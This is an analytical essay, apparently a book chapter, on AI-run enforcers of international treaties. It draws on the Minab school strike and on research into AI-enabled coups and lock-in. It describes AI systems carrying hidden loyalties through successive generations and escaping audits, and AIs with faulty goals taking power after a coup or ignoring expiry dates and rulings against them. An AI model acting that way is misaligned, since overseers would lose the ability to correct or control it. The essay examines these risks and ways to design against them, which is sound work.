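On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182. The American forces were fighting a war rather than enforcing a treaty, but an armed enforcer would also have to choose targets and could make the same kind of mistake.

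Some of the facts are well documented. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images showed that it had since been walled off from the base and given a separate entrance. The United States was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

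The explanation for the mistake comes mainly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarizes Bloomberg's report of their account. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence in the listing stayed high. The regional command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site.

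Commanders may also have been warned. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said senior officers bypassed database alerts about badly outdated intelligence because they were in a hurry to supply targets.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike recklessly and that this was a war crime (*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, The Straits Times). The mission said American forces acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it. American officials say their operations follow the law of armed conflict. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose and that a mistake or old intelligence could explain the strike.

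How much AI contributed is still disputed. Investigators reportedly found that staff had relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated information. In a statement quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others who blame the people who compiled the target lists over many years, and argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since a careful comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. None of this reporting shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

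If the officials' account is right, adding more reviewers would have helped little. If five reviewers look at different evidence and each has an even chance of noticing an error, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time. But if they all read the same database entry, the other four add little to the first. Palantir has reportedly since added tools to Maven that search for reasons to reject a target. This is sensible because a reviewer who has to find evidence against a target is less likely to accept the listing on trust.

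Learning from the mistake has also been slow. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and the regional command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews. An official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. An enforcer that controls its own records could prevent such a check, so someone outside it would need the right to see those records.

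### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one AI model may share the same blind spots, while human reviewers bring different experience to a case. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, proposes letting many AIs with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and taking a majority vote. This works well against random errors but not against errors that every copy makes. Suppose each copy makes a random error in 10 percent of cases, and one case in 50 contains something that fools every copy. Five copies will get about 2.8 percent of cases wrong and fifteen about 2 percent, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 2 percent.

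A cheat who discovered how to fool the model could fool every copy of it at once. Ordinary software already has this weakness, since a single flaw can affect many machines. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

Buying systems from several developers reduces the danger if the systems have to agree before acting. If three developers' systems each have a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are faulty is 2.8 percent. But the chance that at least one is faulty is 27 percent, so using several developers increases the danger if each system controls weapons that it can fire alone. Systems from different developers may also interpret the same treaty differently, and the parties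 would have to inspect all of them.

### How someone could capture the enforcer

An enforcer is captured when one of the parties it is supposed to restrain gains control of it. Bribery is the familiar method, and experiments with people have shown how damaging it can be. AI would create other methods. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three ways one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Each could also lead to control of an international enforcer.

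The most visible route is to replace people with AI systems that obey only their leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and on workers who might strike. An army of robots would remove that check. The robots could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they were built. A military in a hurry might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. They might then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that helped the leader seize power.

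AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If an AI company's engineers were obedient AIs, the head of the company could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them ran an army. A whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so one act of sabotage might compromise all of it.

Repeated audits should make it harder for a secret loyalty to persist across generations of AI systems. If three generations each faced an independent audit with the 58 percent detection rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, a secret loyalty would have about a 7 percent chance of passing all three. If each audit missed the same signs, the chance would stay at 42 percent. It would be higher if the auditors were AIs from the compromised line.

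The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. A small group could use such systems to build its own weapons or take over the state's robots. It might not need many weapons or robots, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they kept the rest of the army from intervening. Exclusive access would also help with the other routes. For example, a company's leaders could use it to hide loyalties from outside auditors.

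*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their AIs should behave, and let several independent groups test whether the AIs follow them. AIs that do research would refuse to insert secret loyalties. Auditors would examine the models, training data and training code, and the security around all three would have to withstand the developer's own executives. Developers would share their best systems with several independent parties. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup.

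*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. But it argues that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that people may never try to seize power if no clear opportunity arises. Leaders also have reason to restrain one another now if they don't know who will have the advantage later. These arguments are persuasive for a democracy with working courts and rival companies, but less so for a country that has neither.

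Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with a central enforcer. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. An enforcer strong enough to defeat any state would concentrate force even more than such a project, and no army could stop whoever captured it. The limit on how much force one person may direct could still apply to the people in charge of the enforcer, but not to an AI that directs the force itself.

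If the leaders of a coup had misjudged their AI systems' real goals, the systems might help them take power and later take it for themselves.

### How AI could keep a constitution in force

Later generations usually have some chance to undo a human institution's mistakes, because officials retire, their successors have different priorities, and rival powers appear. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these sources of change. An institution built on AGI might pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

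The argument begins with preserving what the founders meant. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess how it applies to situations its writers never imagined. An institution could instead store an AI mind that understands the founders' intentions and ask it about each new case. Digital storage makes this record very durable. If each copy of a piece of data has a one-in-a-million chance of damage between repairs, and repairs use the version found in most of three copies, that version will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With nine copies, the chance falls to about one in 10<sup>28</sup>. Keeping copies in many places would protect against local disasters.

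The institution must also act on what it has stored. Human officials have goals of their own, such as status and security, but the institution could give every necessary task to AIs whose only goal was to carry out the constitution. This assumes that people learn to give AIs the goals they intend. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that enough time and effort would solve this problem, but doesn't claim that anyone will make the effort. It warns that if people fail and keep building stronger systems anyway, AIs with other goals may end up in permanent control.

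Even faithful AIs might change as they learned about the world. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgment. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could regularly reset AIs with routine jobs to an earlier, well-tested state, and have other AIs supervise those that needed long experience.

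A very cautious institution might keep its AIs away from any argument that could change their values, even if this ended progress in philosophy. It might also stop technological progress to prevent new situations. These measures would protect the constitution from new ideas, including any that showed it was wrong.

Finally, the institution has to defend itself. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. It could then build enough loyal AIs to watch everyone else. It would need to prevent others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. Energy sources that don't need sunlight would let it survive an asteroid impact or a volcanic winter, and in a few billion years it could leave before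 the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

Few outside events could disrupt such an institution. It might meet a stronger alien civilization, run out of energy, or face a physical event that affected the whole universe. It could also end under its own rules, if its values required it to stop or if it left a decision to people who later changed their minds. If AIs that thought hard enough about ethics always came to similar conclusions, an institution could preserve values very different from those conclusions only by forbidding such thinking.

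*AGI and Lock-in* argues only that this is feasible, and the institution would have to be extraordinarily reliable to last as long as the paper envisages. An institution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has even odds of surviving about 700 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it must keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. No test could show that an institution was that reliable, so the argument depends on the institution finding and repairing its faults before they spread. Faults that all its AIs share are the hardest to find. But even a few centuries would be long enough for a bad enforcer to do irreparable harm.

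### Tyranny, collapse and the path between

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian governments had not lasted longer. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. People could also see from freer and richer countries what they were missing. Caplan feared that technology could solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending a ruler's life, and that a world government would leave no better country for comparison. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

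That figure is one person's judgment. North Korea also suggests that succession is less of an obstacle than Caplan thought, since its ruling family has twice passed power from father to son. An AI enforcer with authority over the whole world would have neither weakness Caplan identified, because it would not grow old and there would be nothing outside it. Caplan also warns that people frightened of other global dangers may support a world government that turns out to be worse than those dangers, and this warning applies to the whole idea of such an enforcer.

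Defenders of an enforcer reply that the world can also suffer irreversible losses without one. A war fought with advanced weapons could cause human extinction, and the slow competition Bostrom describes could eliminate everything that makes life worth living. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that if independent groups set off to settle space in different directions, they may never again be able to coordinate, so the lack of a common authority can also become permanent.

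This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify accepting the first available enforcer. Suppose that without an enforcer, the world has a 0.5 percent chance of irreversible disaster each year. An enforcer would end that risk, but one built today has a 20 percent chance of being a permanent tyranny. Twenty more years of research would cut that chance to 5 percent. Waiting would then carry a total risk of about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for building now. If the yearly risk of disaster were 1 percent, the total risk of waiting would be about 22 percent, and building now would be slightly safer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the coming decades are and how quickly enforcers would improve.

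Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a similar choice within countries. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and each keeps the other in check. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it to watch and control everyone, producing a "despotic Leviathan". Or AI might make companies and private groups so capable that people stop relying on the government or obeying it, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

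Bullock, Hammond and Krier think this could happen gradually as AI takes over decisions that officials now make with some discretion. A benefits officer can make an exception for an unusual case, or refuse to apply a cruel rule. An automated agency might be faster and more consistent, but it could carry out a bad policy without anyone objecting. Their proposed remedies include technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that can adapt.

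Their account concerns national governments and applies only imperfectly to an international enforcer. Citizens can restrain a state through elections, courts, newspapers and strikes. Only the member states could restrain an enforcer set over them, and they would have given up many of their weapons. Avoiding both tyranny and collapse would therefore require that the members together be able to correct the enforcer, but that no single member be able to escape it.

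### What it costs to make an enforcer correctable

Any way of correcting an enforcer could also be used to escape the agreement it enforces. The earlier example of the declining power illustrates how much correction a deal can survive. For state A, fighting now is worth 5 and an enforced share of 0.6 a year is worth 6. Once its rival B has grown strong, A could expect only 0.1 a year from war.

An expiry date limits how long a faulty enforcer can do harm. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have run for at most 200 years. If the enforcer's term lasts T years and A then falls back to 0.1 a year, the deal is worth 6 − 5 × 0.9<sup>T</sup> to A. This exceeds 5 once the term reaches 16 years. If A expects B to concede 0.3 a year after the term ends, 11 years is enough. A fairly short term can therefore prevent a war now, because distant losses matter less to A. It works less well for a state that values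 future generations as much as the present one, and both sides may start to rearm as the end approaches.

Amendment rules allow repairs at any time, but B might use them to take back what it promised. Suppose that each year, starting with the second, B has some chance of getting the rules changed so that A's share falls permanently to 0.1. A should still accept the deal if that chance is at most about 2.8 percent a year. Requiring both states' consent would protect A from such a change but, like joint custody of the weights, would let B block repairs.

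A narrow mandate limits the damage an enforcer can do and, as the example of the million acts suggested, can reduce its false accusations. But an enforcer that only inspects data centers can't stop B from using its new strength to fight its way out of the deal, so A has less reason to disarm. A narrow mandate might also need frequent revision as new weapons appear, and each revision is a chance to weaken it.

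Dividing control among several keyholders makes the enforcer harder to capture but also makes legitimate enforcement easier to block. Suppose each keyholder, deciding independently, has a 10 percent chance of joining in a misuse of the enforcer and a 10 percent chance of refusing to support a legitimate use.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that a misuse succeeds | Chance that proper enforcement is blocked |
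|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

With three keyholders, requiring all three keys gives the best protection against capture, but it lets an accused keyholder veto enforcement. Baruch rejected a veto for this reason in 1946. Requiring four keys out of five makes both misuse and blocked enforcement less likely than requiring three out of three, but two rival powers would have to find at least three other keyholders that both considered neutral. The advantage would disappear if the keyholders secretly coordinated or all took advice from the same AI.

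Appeals can correct individual mistakes without changing the enforcer's powers. They help only if the judges can examine evidence that the enforcer did not supply, as the reporting on Minab suggests. They also take time. If B gains 0.3 a year from a breach and can delay its punishment for two years, the penalty must cover the 0.6 B has already gained. The parties could shorten the delay by letting the enforcer immediately impose penalties whose harm it can later undo, such as freezing money or suspending chip deliveries. A missile strike would have to wait for the appeal, and may then come too late if the breach is itself an attack, or an intelligence explosion that takes only hours.

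These remedies work only if the enforcer accepts them. An AI with faulty goals might ignore its expiry date or a ruling against it, and if it controlled most of the world's weapons, nobody could force it to comply. A safer design would make the enforcer depend on something the treaty's members must keep supplying, such as regular codes without which its chips stop working. This protects the members only while the enforcer can't make its own chips or steal the codes. It also lets anyone who can withhold enough codes end the treaty, and a rising power such as B would have good reason to try.
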